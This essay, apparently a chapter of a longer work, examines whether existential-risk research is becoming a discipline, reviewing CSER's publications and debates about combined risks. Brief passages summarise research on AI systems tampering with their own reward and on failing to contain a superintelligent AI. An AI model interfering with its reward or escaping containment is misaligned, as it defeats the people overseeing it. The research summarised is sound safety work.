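Existential risk = existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and his co-authors think the enormous term could be a different one:

Existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure

In the second version, a minor shock could start the collapse of a civilisation that is already fragile enough. The argument allows for exceptions, since no amount of social resilience would help if a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable.

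Their evidence comes mainly from historians and anthropologists who have studied how civilisations fell, sometimes after quite small disturbances. This evidence supports the claim that a small hazard can end a society, but not the claim that one can end humanity, because those collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. Their answer is that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, so a modern collapse might leave no region unaffected. This is a reasonable inference, but it cannot be confirmed from historical evidence.

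The approach also makes the subject very large. Their examples of vulnerability and exposure include flaws in computer chips, greeting customs that spread disease, and the growth of cities. They concede that the extra complexity makes it harder to design a response, and that trying to remove one weakness may create another. Their categories give a government some help in setting priorities, because law and policy can do little about weaknesses that come with being human but more about those that people neglect or create. But they do not show which weaknesses add most to the danger.

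### An ecologist's view

Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza came to the subject from environmental science. Their paper, *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), grew out of Kareiva's keynote at the 2016 conference. They began with Hollywood, because they thought films might lead people to look for danger in the wrong places. They reviewed the highest-grossing films of each year from 1956 to 2016, and found 59 about disasters in general and ten about environmental collapse. In the ten environmental films, greedy companies or a short-sighted society were at fault. Scientists' ignorance of how ecosystems behave, which worries Kareiva and Carranza most, was never the cause.

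Kareiva and Carranza then turned to the "planetary boundaries", limits on environmental damage that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. They judged six unlikely to involve existential risk: nitrogen, phosphorus, land use, chemical pollution, particles in the air and the loss of species. Many conservationists would object to including the loss of species. Kareiva and Carranza accepted that the planet could lose half its species, but pointed out that newcomers often replace the species that disappear from a given place. They could not identify a mechanism by which a global loss on that scale would end civilisation.

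That left climate change, freshwater and ocean acidification, which differ from the other six in how they develop. When smog killed 12,000 people in London in 1952, Britain quickly brought in pollution controls, because the harm was immediate and obvious. The harm from carbon dioxide comes much later, and warming can cause further warming. When snow and ice melt, for example, the exposed surface reflects less sunlight, so the temperature rises and more ice melts.

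Separate problems can also make each other worse. Many American dams are ageing and were built for less extreme weather than the country now has. In early 2017 heavy rain severely damaged the spillways of the Oroville Dam in California, and the authorities ordered about 190,000 people to leave.

These examples show how easily specialists can miss an interaction, but all are local or regional disasters that fall short of human extinction. The two authors define an existential outcome as the end of civilisation as we know it "either regionally or globally", a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. They cite neither Bostrom nor Rees. They conclude, much as Liu and his co-authors do, that interactions matter more than single events, but they reached this conclusion through ecology and could have published it in an environmental journal.

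Kareiva and Carranza's paper, which hardly used the field's concepts, appears to have attracted more citations than Liu and colleagues' paper, which was written to improve them. Scinapse lists 48 citations for the first, and a University of Copenhagen record lists 16 for the second. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different databases, and environmental scientists are a far larger audience. Micu (2018) described the ecologists' argument for general readers in *Ignorance is more deadly than evil, despite what blockbusters show*, on the website ZME Science. Masaryk University, in the Czech Republic, also used their paper as course material for *Unintentional and natural threats to security* (2018), a security studies class.

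### A textbook

Five years after the special issue, the centre produced *The Era of Global Risk: An Introduction to Existential Risk Studies* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a book for students and people working to reduce the risks. It contains eleven commissioned essays. Some explain how to study and manage global risks, and others cover the main sources of danger: environmental breakdown, new technologies, natural disasters and nuclear weapons. The book opens with Beard and Bronson's history of the people who worked on these dangers, which traces the subject back about 75 years.

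The textbook takes for granted that nuclear war and volcanic eruptions belong in the same book, since both could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It also assumes that people can do something about such threats, and it aims to help the world move from an era of global risk to one of "global safety".

The contributors did not have to agree about basic concepts. The chapter on ecological collapse rejects existing definitions of "existential" as unhelpful for assessing catastrophic risk, and dismisses the common question of whether climate change is an existential threat. An introductory chemistry book would not normally dispute the definition of an element. Such disagreement is useful for students to see, but it means the field's terminology was still unsettled when its textbook came out.

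All four editors were connected with the centre, which also funded the book. CSER's *New Book* (2023) describes the authors as experts "working at or collaborating with" the centre. Contributors from outside the centre included Lindley Johnson of NASA, who spoke at the 2020 conference.

### An anthology

The companion volume, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), came out two weeks before the 2024 conference and is more ambitious. Beard and Hobson intended its 23 chapters, arranged in four parts, to show how researchers had developed the field's foundations and methods and what they had found out with them.

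| Part | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| History, concepts and norms | 1–5 | A history of the field; a critique of its original assumptions; the papers by Avin and Liu |
| Methods, tools and approaches | 6–11 | A comparison of ways to estimate probabilities; a dataset on how long states last |
| Risk drivers and impacts | 12–17 | Volcanoes near vital infrastructure; climate change and food shortages; early warning signs for AI |
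| Policy, institutions and impacts | 18–23 | Nuclear diplomacy; autonomous weapons; what pension funds can do |

The editors begin with the ancient story of the flood, in which angry gods send a single disaster to punish human failings and one man, forewarned, survives by building a boat. Beard and Hobson see traces of this story in modern thinking about risk, for instance in the hope of sitting out a nuclear winter in a bunker. They think it also explains why people so often ask existential-risk researchers which catastrophe to worry about most, as if survival depended on predicting the right one. They would rather researchers studied slow damage that arises within human societies, and ways to make everyone more resilient. The argument resembles one about Hollywood by Kareiva and Carranza, who also mentioned the flood in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

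Several chapters put this approach into practice. Lara Mani and two co-authors mapped active volcanoes alongside shipping routes, factories and other vital infrastructure. They found that a fairly small eruption near this infrastructure could do harm around the world, so an eruption's size is a poor guide to its danger. Amritha Jayanti and Avin simulated the inquiry that might follow a death caused by an autonomous weapon, and concluded that a narrow requirement of "human control" would probably not be enough to govern such weapons.

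Some of the chapters had appeared elsewhere. Three, by Avin, Liu and Jones, each with co-authors, come from the 2018 special issue. Currie's chapter on creativity in science first appeared in a philosophy of science journal, and the comparison of methods for estimating probabilities is the review CSER had published by early 2020. The bioengineering chapter has 2020 in its title. By reprinting such work, the editors were choosing what newcomers should read, and in that sense the anthology proposes a canon, a set of works that people in the field can expect one another to know.

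In the notes before the chapters, the editors point out connections between chapters. They call the approach to vulnerability and exposure in the paper on boring apocalypses "now widely adopted" and refer readers to other chapters that use it. The paper's sixteen citations do not suggest that it reached a wide audience, but its three main terms were already common in disaster studies, so researchers could use them without citing it.

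### Decision theory and AI

The collection in *Synthese*, by contrast, grew out of a series of workshops on decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all contribute to the subject. CSER began the series in 2017 with another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. According to DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the participants met in Cambridge, Munich and Canberra, and a fourth workshop in Beijing was cancelled because of the pandemic.

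Here too, CSER set out to build a community, announcing that the first workshop would do so and identify useful research programmes. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, the main funder of the 2016 conference on catastrophic risk, paid for the workshop together with the Hauser-Raspe Foundation. The collection's editorial, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price 2021), says that work on AI needed a new interdisciplinary community, and that decision theory was a good place to start one because it already connected so many disciplines. Yang Liu is a Cambridge philosopher who had no part in the paper on boring apocalypses, and Huw Price was one of CSER's founders.

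The editors invited submissions from anyone. PhilEvents' *Synthese Special Issue on Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists suggested topics such as causality, probability and game theory, and says that review would be double-blind. Of the seven papers in the collection, three have an author who spoke at the first workshop, judging by the speakers listed in PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017*.

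Two of the papers directly concern how AI systems behave. Caspar Oesterheld writes about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already set the prizes according to its forecast of the player's choice. Some theorists say the player should consider only what the choice will cause, while others say the player should also treat it as evidence of what the predictor has done. Oesterheld asks which theory would describe an AI whose only goal is a high score from an overseer. The overseer also needs a theory to award the score, and Oesterheld works out when the AI's behaviour is governed by its own theory and when by the overseer's.

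Tom Everitt and three co-authors study AI systems that learn from rewards. Interfering with the reward might be easier for such a system than doing its task. The four set out design principles that would remove the incentive to interfere. One of the co-authors, Victoria Krakovna, had helped to organise the 2016 conference on catastrophic risk.

Most of the other papers could have appeared in any issue of *Synthese*. Reuben Stern examines whether causes must come before their effects, and Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda extend a general theory of rational preference. None of the seven abstracts mentions extinction or global catastrophe. The publisher later republished the collection as a book, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, for readers in philosophy and related fields.

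CSER's members were trying two strategies, publishing in established journals and editing their own volumes. A paper in *Synthese* has to satisfy reviewers who may not care about existential risk, and it helps its author's career in an ordinary philosophy department, which probably makes it easier to recruit good people. But readers don't need to learn anything about existential-risk studies to follow such a paper, and its author may never think of existential-risk studies as a field. In the Cambridge volumes, the editors could put volcanologists next to nuclear diplomats and encourage them to share a vocabulary, but they then had to find readers and critics for a subject most academics had never heard of. The issue of *Futures* falls between the two strategies, since it gave the new subject space in an existing journal.

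Even if the *Synthese* strategy succeeded, it would not produce a discipline. It could still reduce the risk from AI, which matters more if the goal is safety than if it is to establish an academic department.

### A canon of the field or of the centre

One objection to treating the anthology as a canon is that its editors worked at CSER and chose mostly CSER's work. At least 20 of the 23 chapters have an author who has worked there. Luke Kemp wrote or co-wrote eight chapters and Beard six, and fourteen chapters have Kemp, Beard or Avin as an author. The 2018 special issue made smaller claims for the field but drew on a wider group of authors. Only two of its fourteen research papers, those by Currie and by Avin's group, clearly came from the centre.

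The omissions support the objection. Bostrom's definition is the usual starting point for work on existential risk, yet he wrote none of the chapters, so a reader who knew only the anthology would learn about his ideas from other people's accounts. An anthology meant to represent the whole subject would surely have included one of his papers.

The figures exaggerate the centre's dominance in one respect, because they count a chapter even if only one of its many authors worked there. Kemp, for example, had more than fifteen co-authors on the bioengineering chapter, which identifies twenty issues that need further research. The editors also included *Democratising Risk*, a sharp attack on the field's original approach, although Kemp was one of its two authors.

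Beard and Hobson want the anthology to show researchers moving away from speculation and alarm towards rigour and openness, and do not claim that it collects the best work from everywhere. They contend that it signals "the establishment of an entirely new field of study". The chapters are good evidence that the Cambridge group had developed a recognisable approach of its own, with an emphasis on vulnerability, many possible futures and practical policy. A new field depends on what people outside the group do with that approach, so the chapters are much weaker evidence that one exists.

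At least one course outside Cambridge recommends the centre's textbook, *The Era of Global Risk*. The course, *Anthropogenic Civilizational Risks*, is compulsory for master's students of sustainable development at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic. Its teachers have no evident tie to Cambridge. They recommend twelve works, including the textbook, Bostrom's 2013 paper, and reports on climate change and nuclear weapons, but not the anthology.

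## The case for a single discipline

Few advocates of studying existential risks together have asked for a discipline in Krishnan's full sense, with its own degrees and departments. Rhodes and Häggström came closest in their 2019 editorial. Others have written of a "field" or a "science", but their combined reasons make a case for a discipline: different catastrophic risks pose the same problems for researchers, the risks affect one another, and no existing department is responsible for studying them together.

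Parts of this case are older than the Cambridge centre. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page for a 2008 conference and book, lists "pragmatic reasons for addressing global catastrophic risks as a single field". Attention is scarce and protection is expensive, so anyone deciding how to allocate them has to compare risks. In *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Seth Baum (2015) wrote that researchers increasingly studied such threats "as one integrated field". Economists, philosophers, astronomers and risk analysts were contributing to it, along with specialists in each danger.

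### Shared problems

The 2018 conference dealt with difficulties that arise whatever the threat. CSER listed similar ones in the programme for its 2022 conference: finding sound methods for studying very unlikely events, reaching a worldwide audience and turning research into policy. People who work on one risk may therefore learn from progress on another. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly argued that psychological findings about how people misjudge risk apply to many dangers.

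In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie gives the example of Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons". People find it hard to imagine disasters they have never experienced, and they may care less as the number of victims grows. Courts and regulators normally give people a reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker for a disaster in which the courts and regulators would collapse too. These problems apply to both huge eruptions and engineered viruses, so one group of researchers could study them for both.

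The main objection is that the dangers may have too little in common for shared methods to work. Currie himself calls them "a motley bunch". *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) discusses two cases that show how much they differ. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids with Newtonian mechanics, a record of past impacts and surveys of the sky. One study combined probability distributions for an asteroid's size, speed, density and angle of approach. It found that most of the risk of a collision releasing at least 200 megatons of energy comes from objects between 300 metres and one kilometre across. Earlier studies had found that only larger objects could do so much damage.

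There is no comparable record for AI far more intelligent than humans. Barrett and Baum instead drew a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a disaster to happen. Among other things, people would have to build such a system, fail to contain it, fail to give it safe goals and fail to deter it from acting on dangerous ones. The tree makes the assumptions explicit, but any probabilities entered in it are very uncertain, and knowing how to track asteroids is little help in estimating them.

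The best reply is that neither analysis shows what would happen after a catastrophe. Physicists can calculate the energy of an impact, but nobody knows what it would do to civilisation. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath the largest uncertainty in the subject, and a poorly studied one, because researchers have concentrated on causes. Survivors of an eruption, a nuclear war or a pandemic would all need to feed themselves, keep order and rebuild. A discipline could study whether they would be able to, and leave the causes to geologists and virologists.

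That object of study is narrower than the one supporters usually claim, and it fits some threats poorly. Liu and his co-authors conceded that resilience would not help against a physics experiment that ruined this region of space, and Baum and Barrett think the same may be true of a superintelligent AI. Such disasters are the most certain to end humanity, and they would leave no aftermath to study. Researchers therefore have to work on the causes, where the threats have the least in common.

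### Risks that combine

CSER's 2022 programme also makes the stronger claim that the century's challenges are so connected that "none of these risks can be studied in isolation". Taken literally, this is wrong, because astronomers have searched the solar system for asteroids on an imminent collision course, and found none, without help from people who study other risks. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who study each risk separately will miss part of the danger.

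Some evidence supports the weaker claim. In a statement of principles, CSER (2024) pointed out that Covid-19, though far from the worst possible pandemic, left societies less able to deal with their other problems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite research on mass extinctions, which suggests that communities of species had already lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruptions wiped them out. If so, studying only the asteroid or the eruptions would miss part of the explanation.

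An invented example shows how much a combination of disasters could matter. Suppose that a vast eruption and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening in a given century, and that neither makes the other more likely. Either one alone would end civilisation in 1% of cases, but both together would end it in 20%, because survivors of the first would lack the food and hospitals to get through the second.

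- Exactly one disaster: 2 × 10% × 90% = 18%, and 18% × 1% = 0.18%
- Both disasters: 10% × 10% = 1%, and 1% × 20% = 0.20%
- Total risk to civilisation: 0.18% + 0.20% = 0.38%

More than half of the risk comes from centuries with both disasters, although these are eighteen times rarer than centuries with only one. A volcanologist who considered only eruptions would put the risk at 0.10%, and an epidemiologist would give the same figure for pandemics. Their estimates would add up to 0.20%, about half the true total, even though neither specialist had made a mistake within their own subject.

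The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, as the following variations show.

| Change to the example | Total risk | Share from the combination |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.38% | 53% |
| Both disasters together end civilisation in 2% of cases | 0.20% | 10% |
| Each disaster has a 1% chance per century | 0.02% | 9% |
| The disasters make each other worse only if they happen within ten years of each other | 0.23% | 16% |
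| Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall, but a 30% chance in a century when the other happens | 0.74% | 81% |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about joint damage. In the original example, the combination outweighs the single disasters only if both together end civilisation in more than 18% of cases. If the harms simply add up, which is roughly what the 2% figure represents, specialists working separately would miss very little. The argument is also weaker for rarer disasters, because the chance of two independent disasters is the product of their separate chances and so falls faster than either one. A society that recovers within ten years would usually face the two disasters separately.

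The case for joint study is stronger if the risks are linked. If one disaster can set off another, or if both have a common cause such as a breakdown in international order, they will coincide more often than independent events would. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of threats. Ten threats make 45 pairs, though most of those pairs may be harmless.

A sceptic can object that nobody knows the real equivalent of the 20%. With no past cases from which to estimate it, specialists in combinations would be guessing at their most important number. Supporters can answer that a government which ignores the combination is also guessing, since it in effect sets the extra danger at zero. This is fair, but it shows only that the question deserves attention. Researchers might study it for decades without producing a useful estimate.

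Measures against one risk can also affect others. Avin's group argued that some measures help against several threats at once, but Baum and Barrett pointed out that others involve a trade-off between risks. A superintelligent AI might prevent other catastrophes if its goals are safe, but might cause one if they are not. Whether to launch it therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it, which an AI specialist cannot judge alone.

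To compare measures against different threats, Baum and Barrett propose a common unit:

Cost-effectiveness = (probability of catastrophe without the measure − probability with it) ÷ cost

A government with a fixed budget would then choose the set of measures that lowers the total probability most. It could not rank the measures one by one, because their effects overlap. A second emergency food reserve, for example, may add less protection than the first. The formula treats all catastrophes as equally severe, a simplification that Baum and Barrett acknowledge. Even so, it shows how the Oxford institute's argument about scarce resources applies in practice, since somebody has to put the different risks on one scale.

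### Who studies the combinations

Avin and his co-authors observe that single disciplines typically study individual scenarios. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* reports that research centres, too, more commonly concentrate on one existential risk, such as climate change or nuclear war, and that only a handful address several. Even people who stress the connections between threats often write about them separately. The foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) describes threats as "interlinking and reinforcing one another", but the report covers most of them one at a time.

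Yet researchers from existing disciplines have found at least one very important combination. In the 1980s they warned of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. They connected weapons, fires, climate and farming long before anyone founded a centre for existential risk. Mikhail Gorbachev later reported that the research influenced his efforts to reduce the nuclear danger. Baum and Barrett, who recount this history, also mention an emerging field of global systemic risk. Its researchers map how a disturbance spreads through networks such as ports and power grids, so they could also claim the study of combined risks as their subject.

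Supporters of a discipline can reply that nuclear winter had an unusually effective advocate in the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was then at the height of his fame. Other combinations may have no such advocate, and a permanent group that looked for them would leave less to chance. This is a good argument for a permanent group, but not necessarily for a university department. Some researchers think people in existing disciplines can do the work if they cooperate.

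### Currie's case for a more exploratory science

Currie gives a different reason for treating the subject separately. In a paper first published in 2019, he argues that existential risk requires an unusually exploratory kind of science, which ordinary academic careers discourage.

Currie starts from a trade-off that psychologists and computer scientists call exploration versus exploitation. A gambler with two slot machines can keep trying both to learn which pays better, or settle on the one that has paid better so far. Trying both wastes money on the worse machine, but settling risks getting stuck with it. Currie calls a wide-ranging search "hot", after the fast, erratic molecules of a hot substance. In a "cold" search, researchers work methodically through ideas close to those they already have.

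Whether an answer counts as close depends on what people expect. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 would say 9. But the next number could also be 11, if the sequence is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, if these are the decimal digits of 359/2645. In Currie's sense, a person is more creative the more likely they are to try answers far from their expectations, and a community is more creative the more likely its members are to explore a wide range of answers between them. Cautious researchers can therefore form a creative community if they start from widely different places, while bold researchers may fail to if nobody keeps track of what they have tried.

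Currie thinks modern science favours cold searches, and draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford to explain why. When science became a profession in the nineteenth century, scientists began to depend on the approval of their peers. After the Second World War they also had to win grants from panels of peers, who tend to prefer projects with definite goals and likely results. As large laboratories grew, bold research became riskier still, because a leader who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there.

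The job market also gives young scientists good reason to choose safe topics. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature* reporting that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post. Work that crosses disciplines is seldom safe, because the best-regarded journals mostly publish work central to their own discipline. Merely taking a radical idea seriously can damage a scientist's standing, which CSER's co-founder Huw Price calls a "reputation trap".

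Currie accepts that cold searches may be best for most of science, but he thinks existential risk is different because researchers lack past cases and do not know whether they have identified all the dangers. The systems involved are also "wild", meaning their parts are too entangled to study separately and outside shocks make them behave erratically. An extreme solar flare, for instance, could kill the roughly half a million people in the air at the time, disable every satellite and temporarily remove the ozone layer. Nobody can say with confidence how trade, health and politics would then affect one another. Researchers who pursue only a few favoured hypotheses in these conditions could easily miss the important one.

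He therefore wants a "well-adapted" science, in which incentives encourage the research that the problem requires. Choosing the right questions is not enough if pursuing them damages scientists' careers. One of his models is conservation biology, which Michael Soulé described in 1985 as a "crisis discipline". It includes ecologists, vets and experts in land management, who share a goal more than a method and often have to recommend action before they have as much evidence as they would like. Another model is palaeontology, where researchers make up for scarce evidence by building speculative scenarios, looking for ways to test them and borrowing any technique that helps.

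Other philosophers doubt that more creativity would improve science. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, questions how well Currie's account applies and concludes that the relationship between creativity, conservatism and healthy research is still poorly understood. Alexander Bird, in *The tension between creativity and truth*, suspects that science already overvalues creativity at the expense of truth. He cites as evidence the replication crisis, in which scientists who repeated published studies often failed to get the same results.

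Bird's worry is especially serious for existential risk because a bold hypothesis about human extinction may never be decisively tested, whereas a psychologist can repeat a doubtful experiment. Currie admits that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A community that followed his advice would also need members who could recognise a bad idea without waiting for events to refute it.

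### A new discipline or different funding

Currie calls the study of existential risk "an emerging discipline", but the reforms he mentions mostly concern funding and publishing. The US National Science Foundation has offered grants for exploratory research, and the journal *PLOS ONE* publishes any result that its reviewers judge methodologically sound. He also cites Avin's work on trials of other ways to allocate grants. Universities and funders could adopt all of these reforms without creating new departments.

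Parts of Currie's argument even count against a discipline. He lists disciplinary boundaries among the causes of conservatism, along with training that teaches students which questions are respectable. A discipline of existential risk would have both. Its students would read the same founding texts and learn the same methods, so they would share expectations about which ideas were worth trying. Geologists, lawyers and computer scientists who stay in their own departments start from more varied positions. By his own definition, they may form the more creative community if they hear about one another's work.

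A geologist who spends five years studying how eruptions might interact with pandemics still needs an employer who values the result and reviewers who can judge it. A discipline could provide both. Its members would also share enough training to find one another's mistakes, which would partly answer Bird, but that training would narrow the range of ideas they explored. Currie's argument supports secure posts and long-term funding more strongly than it supports a discipline. A research centre could also provide both if its money lasted.

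## The case for a perspective shared by many disciplines

Currie called existential-risk research an emerging discipline, but in their 2018 introduction he and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that the field could have strict bounds. This was because they expected people to discover further catastrophic risks, and thought governments would have to prepare for known and unknown ones at many levels. The framework they suggested amounts to a question that people in any discipline can ask about their own subject.

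An engineer might ask how a new technology would change the overall danger to humanity, as Halstead did for cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. A political scientist might ask whether parliaments are suited to a world in which some mistakes are irreversible. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped societies would routinely ask such questions as they developed technology and institutions. They still wanted specialists to study the catastrophes themselves. But a separate discipline would have much less to do if enough economists, lawyers and biologists took up these questions.

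### Existential risk as a question for other subjects

Economists have already used human extinction in this way, in their disagreements about what could justify discounting future benefits. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discussed possible human extinction as one morally acceptable justification, as Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) point out in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. A benefit a century from now is worth less if there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. If the chance of extinction is p in every year, a benefit t years away should count for:

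Weight = (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>

With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a benefit in 100 years keeps about 90% of its weight. With a 1% chance it keeps only 37%, which makes cutting emissions for the sake of later generations look much less worthwhile. Economists can do this calculation with the tools of their own field, but they have to get the annual chance of extinction from someone else.

Beard and Torres describe an older example, the geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for discovering that radiation can cause mutations. In 1955 he joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, largely through the slow effects of fallout. His expertise on this danger came from ordinary work in genetics.

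A more ambitious argument concerns what counts as a risk. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, with many things contributing to it. Cooke, in an introduction to risk research for followers of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), gives an imaginary example in which climate change, inequality and misinformation spread by AI drive terrorists to release engineered viruses, and badly run governments fail to respond in time. Calling this "extinction from synthetic biology" would leave out most of the causes. Political scientists, economists and virologists would each understand a part of it, and none of the parts belongs to a separate subject called existential risk.

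Supporters of a discipline can fairly reply that epidemiology is a discipline, even though disease also has countless contributing causes, from bacteria to bad housing. But epidemiologists can count cases of a disease and compare places where it is common with places where it is rare. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so people who study what contributes to it depend more heavily on the methods of the subjects they come from.

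### Kuhlemann's "sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral student at University College London, thought some dangers were especially likely to fall between disciplines. She divided catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones at the 2018 Cambridge conference and again in a paper that November. Cooke summarizes her argument as three contrasts.

| | "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
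|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Neat: established disciplines already cover them | Messy: they cut across disciplines |
| Onset | Sudden, within hours or a few years | Gradual, so that people's idea of what is normal shifts |
| Cause and remedy | Advanced technology is the cause, the cure or both | Human behaviour is the main cause, and the remedy may require radical social change |
| Examples | Asteroid impacts, a hostile AI, pandemics | Overpopulation, climate change |

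Overpopulation, Kuhlemann's main case, does not fall within a single discipline as asteroids fall within astronomy. A demographer can project how many people there will be, but whether that is too many depends on farming, water supplies and how much each person consumes. What to do about it is a question for ethics and law. No existing institution deals with the whole problem, which makes it hard to study, explain and fund. In her talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann argued that people neglect such risks, play them down or describe them as something else, although they may be more urgent than some of the sexy ones.

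Some risks are hard to classify. The artist who blogged about the conference put climate change among the sexy risks, but Cooke lists it as unsexy. Cooke's classification fits the criteria better, since warming builds gradually and results from the way people live. Yet climate science is a large and well-organised field, so a messy risk can evidently have an established field of its own.

Overpopulation is also a doubtful example of neglect. Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, blames the lack of attention on the problem's complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination. According to Cooke, the vast majority of scholars of catastrophic risk do not take overpopulation seriously, and they may have considered it and disagreed. The subject also has an ugly history that could put them off. Beard and Torres note that some early books on population growth and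 environmental collapse were full of racial prejudice. Kuhlemann's three contrasts can still be useful to someone who rejects her main example.

The distinction between sexy and unsexy risks can support either side of the argument about disciplines. If no existing discipline covers the unsexy risks, a new one could. So far, though, researchers who use the vocabulary of existential and global catastrophic risk have not favoured them. Jehn and colleagues found that about a quarter of the field's publications each year focus on AI, a typical sexy risk, and that ecosystem collapse gets surprisingly little attention. Ecologists had been studying such collapses for decades under other names. The emphasis on AI may simply reflect the interests of the field's founders, but it shows that research in a general field can also concentrate on particular risks.

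### What established fields already offer

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the existing communities of risk researchers a "vital resource" and wanted stronger connections with them. Disaster researchers are an obvious first choice, because they have long studied why similar hazards do far more harm in some places than in others. Their "pressure and release" model traces a disaster back through three stages. Root causes, such as the way a country distributes land and power, create more specific pressures, such as the rapid growth of a city. These pressures leave people in unsafe conditions, perhaps in badly built houses on a steep slope, before an earthquake strikes. Cooke accepts that the model was designed for natural hazards and needs some adapting for technological ones.

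Governments often justify emergency powers by the fear that the public will panic, riot or become helpless. According to Cooke, disaster scholars have found these fears baseless, and researchers on global catastrophic risk have since adopted this finding. A government that prepared for a catastrophe by planning to control its citizens might therefore waste the help they could give.

Risk analysis is harder to apply to existential risk. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer explain in *The need for a new narrative* that the modern concept of risk developed as a way to share commercial losses. An insurer can put a price on a lost ship because many ships sail and the insurer survives the loss, but neither condition holds for human extinction. According to UNDRR, the United Nations disaster office, the paper concludes that nobody should trade existential risks off against other goals, and recommends precaution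 and fixed limits instead. This advice is little help when both choices are dangerous, as in Baum and Barrett's example of deciding whether to launch a superintelligent AI.

The field closest to existential-risk studies is research on systemic risk. Renn, in *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, contrasts systemic risk with conventional risk, which people can contain in one place and trace along a simple chain of causes. Systemic risks cross borders and can suddenly worsen once they pass a tipping point. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to explain how connections can both reduce and increase risk. If someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Similarly, international trade lets a country with a poor harvest import food, but a large enough disruption can spread to everyone.

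Researchers on "polycrisis" go further and study how several global crises become entangled and make one another worse. In one model, slow stresses weaken a system until a sudden trigger pushes it into crisis. But the organisers of the 2024 conference noticed a gap between such work and the study of global catastrophes, and it has not closed. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that researchers on systemic risk and polycrisis typically consider smaller disasters, and have said little about hazards other than climate change, such as nuclear weapons or advanced AI. They could learn from existential-risk researchers to think about the worst cases.

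Volcanic risk shows how much a question can change when researchers from another field take it up. Early researchers of global catastrophes concentrated on hazards, so they asked how large an eruption would have to be. A disaster researcher would also ask what stands near the volcano and who depends on it. Lara Mani and her co-authors pursued that question in their study of small eruptions near vital infrastructure. Arnscheidt and colleagues connect the study with the way networks grow. New links tend to join the places that already have the most links, which creates hubs whose failure affects everyone.

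The borrowed question also suggested different remedies. Since nobody can stop an eruption, one remedy is for governments to maintain backups for the infrastructure it might destroy. Existential-risk researchers have also taken their own questions to other fields. Members of the Cambridge centre collaborated on a report for UNDRR and the International Science Council, which had already worked with the centre on a briefing note about hazards with catastrophic or existential potential.

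### AI safety as a test case

A related view is that specialised fields matter more than a general one. Specialists can develop methods suited to their own danger, and they have a natural audience because most government agencies deal with particular hazards. Jehn and colleagues want more conferences for the whole field and perhaps a journal, but they also recommend special terms that smaller communities can gather around, such as "global catastrophic biological risk", introduced in 2017, and "global catastrophic food failure", a worldwide shortfall of at least 5% over a period of years. They also consider whether researchers should publish in other fields' journals instead of starting their own.

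AI safety is the best test case for this view because it developed partly out of existential-risk research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's formation to the mid-2010s. Early researchers concentrated on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. They drew on Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk, but the field also has roots in safety engineering, including Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems.

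There are now academic meetings devoted to the risks of AI. *The Large-Scale Risks of AI* (Rebera, 2025) is a call for abstracts for a conference in Leuven in June 2026, the second in a series. The organisers were a chair of ethics and AI at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund the first Cambridge conference. Referees were to review the abstracts without knowing who wrote them. The suggested topics included alignment, AI agents and bioterrorism, as well as what "existential risk" means and how to assign probabilities to events that have never happened. The question about probabilities was also on the Cambridge agenda in 2018, so a separate conference on AI still faced problems it shared with the wider field.

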